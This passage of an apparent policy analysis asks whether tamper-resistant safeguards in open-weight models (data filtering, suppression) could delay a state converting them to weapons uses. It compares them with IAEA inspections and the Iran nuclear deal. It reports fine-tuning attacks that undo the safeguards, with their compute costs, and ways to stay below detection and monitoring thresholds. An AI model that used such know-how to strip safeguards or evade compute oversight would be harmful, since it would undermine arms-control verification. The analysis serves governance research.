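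The other studies don't simulate a state either. Hossain and colleagues give the attacker full access to the weights but only 40 trials per method. Zloczower and colleagues vary only the speed and length of training. A safeguard's failure in these tests is therefore more informative than its success. A state can defeat any safeguard that a university team defeats on a modest budget, and with more time, chips and specialists it might also defeat those the team can't.

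### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of data filtering. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents containing terms common in papers on hazardous biology. In one version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main stage of training. The two-stage filter added less than 1 percent to the computation required for training.

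O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on it than the unfiltered one and about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models were still resistant after about 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pre-training failed in less than a tenth of that training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

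O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the hazardous papers to include errors and added them to the training data, expecting this to make the model harder to correct. They found no convincing gain over filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on such documents often raised their scores. They suspect that even false biology familiarized the models with the subject.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later obtained a much lower figure for the same filtered model, which reached 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at their fastest setting. Most of the other safeguards in their comparison lasted between 20 and 66 steps. The two teams' tests aren't equivalent, because O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, after finding that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. Some of the 60 percent may reflect test-taking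 skill. Even so, the measured resistance depends heavily on the attacker's choices and the pass mark, ranging from 126 steps to more than 10,000.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and disputes that the missing knowledge explains the resistance. How much a model knows is separate from how fast it can learn, and the paper gives a simple mathematical example in which a model with no knowledge of a task masters it in a single step. A filtered language model still has general biology knowledge and reading ability to build on.

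Rosati and colleagues also experimented on the filtered model. A change to its weights that took little compute and left its answers the same raised its accuracy on the training questions from 58.5 to 69.3 percent within 293 steps. The unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent. They conclude that the apparent advantage of filtering can vanish, and in the paper's introduction they call it simply an artifact. On questions outside the training set, the change closed only a little over half of the gap, raising the filtered model from 45 to 54 percent, compared with 60 for the unfiltered one. The experiment used three runs per model and a small budget, and they restrict their conclusion to those runs. They claim only that missing knowledge can't guarantee slow recovery, not that filtering is useless.

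A newer method adds active suppression to filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had suggested that resistance training might work better during pre-training than afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

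Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text the suppressed model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, it needed 2.09 million tokens, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. Even when training continued well past the point where it matched the unfiltered model's predictions, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi did not test it against the kind of change that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used.

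### The conversion budget in FLOP

The number of steps or tokens says little about cost until it becomes computation. Using the earlier assumptions (six FLOP per active parameter per token, and 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second on an H100), the longest attack on the filtered model comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about nine hours on one H100, and fine-tuning the ChatBIT model probably took about the same. The table adds estimates for the other tests where one is possible, and for a larger model using the same number of tokens.

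| Case | Tokens | Computation | Time on one H100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) | 2.09 million | 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP | 32 seconds | Model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one |
| Six safeguards on Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters (Zloczower and colleagues) | 5.4 million, if each example has 200 | 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP | 11 minutes | Nearly as harmful as the unprotected model |
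| Filtering, 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 300 million | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 9 hours | Filtered model still resists |
| Filtering, 49 billion active parameters (hypothetical) | 300 million | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | 61 hours | Unmeasured |

The nine hours O'Brien and colleagues spent on their attack do not establish how long it takes to overcome the filter. Full recovery by the same method would take longer, but a better attack might take less time, as both of Rosati's teams suggest.

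The figures cover only computation at an assumed efficiency. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s but have more memory. That is 34 chip-hours, roughly four times the estimate. Memory is one reason to use more than one chip, because fine-tuning all of a model's weights usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 110 gigabytes for this model, and an H100 holds 80. The chips must store all of a model's parameters, and a model with 49 billion active parameters may have far more in total. Fine-tuning all the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill about 200 H100s, although methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer.

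A state would also need several attempts. If it ran 40 trials, as Hossain and colleagues did, and each used four times the estimated chip-hours, converting the 49-billion-parameter model would take about 9,800 chip-hours. A hundred H100s could do that in four days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $20,000.

Data is likely to cost an attacker more than computation. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run a few thousand, and they think good training text is the likelier bottleneck. Because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, they infer that suitable fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take much expert time. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than WMDP, which is a harmless substitute for it, but nobody has measured how much an attacker would need. A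 state that employs its own biologists already has some of the expertise that a criminal group would have to find.

These figures put *b* between almost nothing and a few hundred thousand dollars. The invented example for State A assumed a barrier that added $5 million, far more than any published test has shown. Alternatives to conversion can also limit the gain. Pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 650 H100-days, which comes to only about $31,000 at the same price. A state that wanted a model of this quality could train its own on unfiltered text for less than the WMDP project cost.

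This might be different for larger models, because training a replacement takes far more compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, undoing the suppression took about one ten-thousandth as many tokens as pre-training. If that fraction held for the earlier hypothetical model, which takes 78 days to train on a thousand H100s, recovery would take about eight chip-days. But nobody has measured resistance at that scale for either suppression or filtering. The upward trend that Glarou and Jaggi found covers models only up to 1 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size.

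### What a developer can remove

A barrier is of little use if it also blocks permitted work. The test is whether a developer can remove what the prohibited purpose needs while keeping what civilian users need (separability).

Biological knowledge passes this test in part. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression raised the error measure by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions, the closest subject they wanted to keep, and 0.16 on general questions. The increase was therefore about seven times as large for medicine as for biology, compared with about three times as large under filtering alone. Weapons-related biology might be harder to isolate because it is part of biology, not a neighbouring subject. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a list of terms such as "pathogen", which are also common in ordinary medical texts. The hospitals that State A says it wants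 to serve would be among the users who missed that material.

A model can also regain removed knowledge from its prompt, without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood testers who both supplied the summaries and fine-tuned the models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts the same difficulty with any model that is good at learning from its prompt, even if the developer has successfully removed the knowledge.

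It is debatable how much a filtered model helps an attacker who supplies it with the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could read those documents without the model, so the model adds less. That is a fair point about a novice with a search engine, but a state's laboratory might have thousands of documents and want help combining them, which a filtered model could still give. Filtering does deprive the state of a model that brings up relevant facts nobody thought to supply.

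The training data behind target selection is much harder to separate out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. They suspect it doesn't work for general tendencies such as toxicity, because earlier attempts to filter those out didn't make models reliably harder to corrupt. They didn't test military skills, but a model learns the general abilities behind target selection from most of its training data, not from a small set of documents that a developer could remove.

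The other methods have the same problem. Task blocking needs data that represent the harmful task and differ from data for permitted tasks, but a prioritized list of targets resembles a list of urgent repairs. A trap that destroys the model when someone trains it to rank targets might also go off when a hospital trains it to rank patients. SpecDef currently slows fine-tuning for every purpose, so it would also stop civilian users who downloaded the model to adapt it. Its designers hope later versions can single out particular kinds of data, but that also requires the kinds to differ.

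A developer could still filter out specifically military material, such as manuals on weapons and doctrine. But a state would lose very little, since its army has its own manuals and can add them by fine-tuning, as Scale AI did for Defense Llama.

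## Whether a barrier buys warning time

Few of the safeguards tested so far would delay a state for long. But if a future barrier did, and B learned of the conversion while A was still working on it, B might be able to respond before A had its prohibited system.

Warning time is the time between the first alarm and the completion of the prohibited system:

warning time = conversion time − time until the alarm

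Warning time is the conversion time minus the time until the alarm, both counted from the day A starts work. If A finishes before the alarm, the warning time is zero, so a barrier that lengthens the conversion gives B warning only if the conversion lasts past the alarm. B then has to confirm the alarm, decide what to do and do it. If that takes 60 days, 30 days of warning is little better than none.

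### Conversion times in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, plans its work around the same comparison. Its inspectors count a state's declared nuclear material and try to discover any loss before the state could make a bomb from it. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition gives the same estimates and a target for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

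| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel, compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume a state that already has the workshops, has rehearsed with substitute metals, and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. A cautious estimate for State A would likewise assume that its data, chips and staff are in place before work on the model begins.

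Low-enriched uranium takes months to turn into a bomb, so the agency can check it less often than plutonium. The agency still has to check it, because slow conversion doesn't by itself alert inspectors. Inspectors can also miss a loss. In the 2001 edition, the planned probability of detecting a loss through accounting is 90 percent at the "high" level and only 20 percent at the "low" level.

The targets are also less strict than they look. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for converting metal into bomb parts, because by his estimate Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the target for detecting the loss was a month, since a state could have finished by then. He thought even a month was too short for diplomacy to stop a state. In ten days,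 the agency's staff couldn't prepare a report for its governing board and get the board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

Iran's case shows how long it can take to decide on a response after the first alarm. CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) records that inspectors announced in August 2003 that they had found traces of highly enriched uranium at the Natanz plant. Iran blamed contaminated equipment from abroad. It agreed to suspend enrichment that November, but in August 2005 it restarted an earlier stage of the process and removed IAEA seals from a plant at Isfahan. The IAEA board didn't refer Iran to the Security Council until 2006. The suspension made those years less dangerous than they could have been, but a state that kept working would have had more than two years between the first alarm and the referral.

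### The hope for denatured fuel

The closest precedent for a conversion barrier comes from the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed that an international agency own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material, while nations ran safer activities under license. To widen the range of safe activities, the report suggested denaturing reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element. The fuel would still work in a reactor but would no longer be suitable for a bomb.

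Ordinary chemistry can't separate isotopes of the same element, so a state would need a large industrial plant to recover the bomb material. The report estimated that a nation that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

Twelve days after the report's publication, the State Department (1946) released a clarification by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Two of them, Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the report. The scientists estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had a plant. They therefore advised against counting on even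 a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. They still expected denaturing to help as one part of the plan, and noted that the report had never claimed it would be enough alone.

Most of the hoped-for delay, then, was the time needed to build the plant. State A's equivalent of the separation plant is a data center with competent engineers, and A already has both for lawful reasons. The 1946 plan would also have reserved separation plants for the international agency, so a nation would have raised an alarm just by starting to build one. The agreement between A and B doesn't restrict data centers, so A's use of one wouldn't by itself alert B.

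The report also warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as the technology developed. An international agency could redraw the line, but a developer can't strengthen a barrier in copies that people have already downloaded.

### The year of warning in the Iran agreement

The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program is the best-known attempt to gain a specific amount of time. Its negotiators measured success by breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough material for one weapon once it decides to. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the agreement would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. PBS reported that President Obama and Secretary of State Kerry cited the longer period as proof of a good deal.

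The extra time came mainly from limits on equipment and material. Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. It would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The reasoning is a matter of simple division:

breakout time ≈ enrichment work remaining ÷ enrichment capacity

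In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, writes that enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 units of work. Each of Iran's older centrifuges could do up to one unit a year, so 6,500 of them would take about nine months. Starting from a stock of low-enriched uranium takes less time because part of the work is already done. The Iran nuclear agreement cut the stock, which increased the remaining work, and cut the number of centrifuges, which reduced Iran's capacity to do it. A barrier in a model only adds work, so A can still use as many chips and engineers as it can afford.

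Critics of the agreement doubted that a year would be enough. Heinonen pointed out that breakout time has to cover detecting a violation and acting on it. He expected inspectors to notice an open violation within two weeks and the IAEA board to need another week or two to respond. If Iran tried to conceal a violation, analyzing samples from its plants would take at least two months, and confirming the result about another month. He thought this would leave only three or four months to act. That estimate fits a breakout time of seven or eight months, which he considered possible under the limits then in the news. With a full year, the same steps would leave more than eight months to act.

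The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* predicted that most of the delay in responding to a violation would be political. Governments would have to produce clear evidence, agree that the violation was serious, and then act together. After years of negotiating, they would be reluctant to conclude that the agreement had failed. In the article's example, from the interim deal that preceded the 2015 agreement, Iran fed gas into a new type of centrifuge. The United States told it to stop, but Iran replied that the tests were permitted and would continue. The article also argued that Iran preferred small steps, none blatant enough to provoke a strong response.

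The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, questioned whether more time was useful. Bombing Iran's plants would take a few weeks at most. The extra months would be for diplomacy, and FPRI saw little reason to expect Iran to change its mind once it had started rushing to build a bomb. It suggested the prospect of a prompt attack might do more to deter Iran from starting.

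FPRI also doubted a proposal to disconnect and store Iran's surplus centrifuges in a way that would be slow to reverse. North Korea had undone many similar measures faster than expected. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security couldn't think of any such measure that would take longer than six months to undo. FPRI expected Iran to immediately begin training people to reverse the measures. A state with a protected model could practice even more easily, because if an attack ruined one copy, it could start again with another.

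Defenders of the deal replied that breakout time understates how long Iran would need to make a usable weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that it measures only the time needed to produce the nuclear material for one bomb. Iran would still have to build the bomb and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer, though this work would be easier to hide. One untested bomb would be of little use to Iran, and several would require more material and more time. Inspectors would also have access to both declared and undeclared sites. FPRI agreed that material for one bomb was a poor measure of the danger but drew the opposite conclusion about the deal.

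No one learned whether a year was enough. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In January 2019 the American director of national intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about a year, but in May Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran notified the IAEA of these steps in advance, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The other parties had plenty of warning that the time was shrinking, but they couldn't agree on terms to restore it.

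The limits have since collapsed. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while the agreement's limit was 3.67 percent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *IAEA offers help outlining 'concrete steps' to enact US-Iran deal* reports that the American and Iranian presidents signed a deal in June 2026 under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium. But nuclear negotiations had not begun by November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes the 2015 agreement as defunct. The IAEA could not verify where the 440 kilograms were, and inspectors had not seen them for about 17 months, although the 2001 glossary's target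 for such material is one month.

Restoring the old limits on Iran's nuclear program would no longer restore the old breakout time. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post with rough calculations, estimates that even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, it could produce enough material for a bomb in six or seven months. Iran now has centrifuges several times as productive as the old ones, and in 2025 it was installing them quickly. The author calls the breakout model a cartoon and doesn't know how many centrifuges or factories survived the wars. Still, the same limits delay a state less as its skill improves. A barrier in a published AI model would weaken in the same way, because its design stays fixed while states get better chips and researchers find better attacks.

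### One hundred days for State A

Suppose that A could convert an unprotected model in one day, and that a barrier increases this to 100 days. This is generous, since no published safeguard has been shown to delay conversion by nearly that much. If B's intelligence services take 200 days to find out, the warning time is still zero, because A has already finished. The table gives results for other figures, assuming that B needs 60 days to decide and act.

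| Conversion time with the barrier | Time until the alarm | Warning time | Enough for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 200 days | None | No |
| 100 days | 70 days | 30 days | No |
| 100 days | 20 days | 80 days | Yes |
| 300 days | 200 days | 100 days | Yes |

In practice, B can't know in advance when an alarm will come. Suppose each day of work carries a 0.5 percent chance of giving A away, so that an alarm takes 200 days on average. The chance that B finds out before A finishes is then 0.5 percent for a one-day conversion and 39 percent for a 100-day one. B gets its 60 days only if the alarm comes within the first 40 days of the 100-day conversion, and the chance of that is 18 percent. Delay looks more useful on these assumptions, because A has to keep its secret for longer. But the risk may not be the same every day. For a small team working on a few machines, the ninetieth day of work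 may be much less risky for A than the day it recruited them.

Present safeguards fall well short of these figures. The 40 fine-tuning attempts in the earlier estimate would take a hundred chips about four days. If one succeeded, A would finish ten days before B detected the conversion, even if B were as quick as Heinonen expected inspectors to be in noticing an open violation in Iran.

A can also shorten the delay by adding chips. If the extra work divides evenly among the chips, a barrier that takes 100 days to overcome on 1,000 chips takes ten days on 10,000. More chips help less if the barrier forces A to take many small training steps, because each step has to wait for the one before. But at ten seconds a step, a 100-day delay would require 864,000 steps, and the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 10,000.

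The next-fastest route limits the delay too. If A could pre-train a good enough model of its own in 78 days, as in the earlier example, a barrier that took 100 days to overcome on the same chips would delay it by only 78.

A barrier delays the finished system only if other work has to wait for the model. If A needs 300 days to fit sensors and radios to its drones, it can spend 100 of those days overcoming the barrier and still finish on day 300. Other work is more likely to have to wait for the model in biological-weapons design than in target selection.

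### How a model differs from uranium

The IAEA raises an alarm when material is missing from an inventory. If A copies its civilian model and converts the copy, nothing is missing, because the original stays on the hospital's server and works as before. A may have downloaded the model for lawful reasons long before deciding to convert it, so the download doesn't show when conversion began either. B would need some other sign that A had begun, and judging by the earlier estimates of computation, there might be very little to see.

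A can also convert the model long before a crisis and store the result, in which case a delay of 100 days hardly matters to it. A state can store bomb material too, but inspectors can measure that physical stock and an agreement can limit it. The Iran agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, so inspectors knew how far it was from a bomb. B couldn't set a similar starting point for A without knowing that A had no converted file in storage.

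The Arms Control Association's argument about multiple bombs doesn't apply to AI models either. The IAEA's standard quantity for a bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and a state needs that much again for each additional bomb. A has to overcome the barrier only once and can then copy the converted model as often as it likes. How many copies it can use at once depends on its chips and, for weapons, on its hardware. It could also give a copy to an ally, which wouldn't have to convert the model itself.

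Even a timely alarm would leave B with fewer options than there were with Iran. Heinonen defined action time as the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance, and inspectors could help by watching Iran dilute its uranium or ship it abroad. But B could never confirm that A had deleted its last copy. If B didn't catch A before A finished the work, it would have to protect itself in other ways, perhaps by stockpiling medicines or changing how its forces move and hide. Those preparations might take much longer than 60 days. But they would still be useful if the alarm came after A had finished the system and before A used it, so an alarm can have value even when the warning time is zero.

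### The best case for delay: an older model

Unlike bomb material, a model can become outdated within months. This gives delay a possible value that doesn't depend on an alarm. Lag is how far a converted model trails the best models in use when it is ready. If A starts work on the day a model is released,

lag = the released model's gap behind the best models + conversion time

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by about four months. If a new open-weight model is four months behind when it is released and a barrier takes three months to overcome, the model will be seven months behind by the time A has converted it, even if nobody ever learns of the conversion. By then, the developer may have released a better open-weight model, which A would have to convert from the beginning.

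Lag also makes converting a model early and storing it less attractive. If A keeps a converted model for two years, it enters the crisis with a model more than two years out of date. To stay current, A has to convert each new release, and barriers would add work each time as long as developers keep building them into new models and A can't reuse the method that worked on the last one.

The cheaper routes also limit lag. Apart from the four-month gap, the figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that fine-tuning an unprotected model takes almost no time.

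| A's route | Gap of the starting model | Extra time | Lag when ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the best open-weight model, with no barrier | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| Overcoming a barrier in that model | 4 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| Fine-tuning the next-best model, which has no barrier | 5 months | None | 5 months |
| Fine-tuning the original weights from a domestic laboratory | 4 months | None | 4 months |
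| Copying a strong model through its answers | 4 months, after losses in copying | 2 months | 6 months |

If A has its own laboratory, the barrier adds no delay. A may even be able to use the laboratory to start before the public release, which would make the lag shorter than four months. If A has no laboratory and only the best model has a barrier, A uses the next-best model and loses one month. If every open-weight model has a barrier, A loses two months, because it can still copy. The barrier adds the full three months only if copying fails too.

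A lag of a few months also matters more for some purposes than for others. In battlefield target selection, A's system competes with B's forces, and an older model might be slower or easier to fool. But the agreement also bars B from building a target-selection model, so any advantage for B would have to come from using newer general models for permitted work, such as logistics or spotting decoys. Military researchers have also been willing to use old models, as in the ChatBIT and GPT-3.5 projects.

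Biological-weapons design depends more on whether a model is good enough at all. Suppose a model released in July is the first open-weight model that could give A's specialists the help they need, and they have no other way to get it. A three-month barrier would delay that help until October. They would then get the same help an unprotected model would have given them in July, and the release of better models in the meantime wouldn't matter to them.

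## Whether a barrier forces the work up to a visible scale

Most of the value of delay depends on an alarm. A barrier might itself help to raise one, if overcoming it took so many chips that B could see the facility from outside. This argument has three premises:

- Overcoming the barrier takes far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.
- More computation requires a larger facility.
- Other states can see large facilities.

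The argument also depends on B being able to tell whether A is using a large data center for conversion. A has data centers for lawful work, so B could not tell just by seeing a large one.

### The detection floor

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that data centers become much harder for outsiders to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Facilities of that size are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them.

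The main clue is cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the largest sites need massive chillers, which show up in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a building with 10,000 chips still needs cooling equipment that looks out of place for its size. A building with 1,000 chips can use the kind found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 looks ordinary from the outside. Electricity use also becomes less informative as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many other businesses also draw power steadily day and night.

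The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, one study can show that detection is possible at a given size, but not that smaller facilities are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) similarly think agencies can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

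A state that breaks an agreement will presumably try to hide the work. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if it does, nobody could rule out secret facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Chip records are too incomplete to exclude such facilities. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They describe their estimates for deliberate concealment as very uncertain.

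Seeing a facility may reveal little about its use. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it. If A converted its model inside a large data center that B already knew about, the satellite images wouldn't change.

### The size of barrier required

To force A above the detection floor, a barrier has to satisfy this condition:

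computation needed > chips at the floor × daily output per chip × longest run A will accept

Suppose A wants to finish in 30 days. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s do about 10^25 FLOP in that time. If overcoming the barrier takes less compute than that, A can use a smaller facility and still finish on schedule.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A barrier that forced A above the floor would therefore have to make the attack take more compute than training either model from scratch. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 800,000 times less than 10^25 FLOP.

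A stronger barrier wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because A can train a new model instead. If a model good enough for A's purpose takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, as in the earlier example, A can train it on 1,000 chips in 78 days, and no barrier in someone else's model can make A use 10,000. A barrier can force A to work at a visible scale only if producing any adequate substitute would also require a visible facility.

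More computation requires a larger facility only if the state must finish quickly. Total computation is the facility's size multiplied by its running time, so a state that can wait needs fewer chips. The table gives running times at the assumed rate, ignoring the memory limits of small clusters.

| Computation | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^19 FLOP (the longest tested attack, scaled up to a larger model) | 4 hours | 38 minutes | 4 minutes | 23 seconds |
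| 10^23 FLOP | 181 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP (pre-training the earlier hypothetical model) | 13 years | 2 years | 78 days | 8 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Even if overcoming the barrier took 10^25 FLOP, A could stay at a tenth of the detection floor by spreading the work over nine and a half months. If A were willing to spend a full year, overcoming the barrier would have to take about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP before A needed 10,000 chips, the number at which the work becomes detectable.

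Waiting adds to the lag, so if A wants a competitive target-selection system, it has more reason to build a larger and more visible facility. A biological-weapons program has less reason to hurry.

A may not need to put all its chips in one place either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that large-scale training happens in central, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile". It cites research in which training needed about a hundredth of the usual connection capacity between chips, and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Attempts to overcome a barrier are even easier to split across sites than one large training run, because each attempt can run separately.

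Technical progress also makes the work less likely to reach a visible scale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, which 1,000 H100s could do in a month. Chips also become more efficient, so a 10-megawatt site will hold more computing capacity. The floor measured in H100-equivalents would then rise while the work needed to replace a protected model shrinks.

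### Compute thresholds in a draft agreement

An agreement doesn't have to rely on what satellites can see. It can require states to declare much smaller facilities and then send inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this in order to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. It uses compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which an agreement prohibits or monitors training:

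- For new models, the draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22.
- For models that already exist, it prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP.
- For hardware, it requires states to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility.

The limit on further training exists because of open-weight models. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but that states can still prevent large modifications.

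An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would take about 181 days to reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP at the rate assumed here, or 73 days with the faster, less precise arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. But conversion wouldn't require that much computation. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 8,000 times less than the limit, and the same attack scaled up to a model with 49 billion active parameters would use about 1,100 times less. Full recovery may take longer, but even an attack a hundred times as long on the original model would use about 80 times less than the limit.

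Repeated attempts don't change the result much. The draft counts a large search over training settings as a single run, so A would have to add up all its trials. Forty attacks on the larger model come to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold. With the earlier allowance for inefficiency, they would take about 26 days on 16 H100s if the model fitted on them. The draft wouldn't require A to tell anyone about them, because it restricts computation and not military purposes.

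Memory could be a more promising constraint. The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough to retrain all the weights of an 80-billion-parameter model. A trillion-parameter model would need 200 H100s, which is over the threshold, and a longer run wouldn't by itself reduce the memory required. So if A could overcome a barrier only by retraining every weight of a very large model, it would have to do the work in a declared facility. But no published test has shown that a barrier can rule out methods that train a small set of added weights, and 200 chips is only a fiftieth of the detection floor.

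The other obvious remedy is a lower threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that tracking becomes harder and more intrusive as the clusters that states may run unmonitored get smaller. To catch the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the threshold would have to be about 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 reaches in seven hours. It would then also cover a hospital adapting a model to its own records.

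Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that set thresholds for training, with prohibitions starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical threshold for further training of existing models. Another proposal, *A Narrow Path*, would require a license for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little computation it takes. As written, that rule could cover conversion, but inspectors would still have to detect the conversion.

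States have sometimes left an activity out of an agreement because they couldn't detect it. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect. An AI agreement that followed this example would regulate the training of large models but not the conversion of released ones.

### How uranium enrichment became smaller

Uranium enrichment once required the kind of scale that a barrier to converting models would have to impose. In the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium partly by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous membranes. The main building of the K-25 diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long and covered more than 40 acres. A state that relied on this method needed a huge industrial site and a great deal of electricity.

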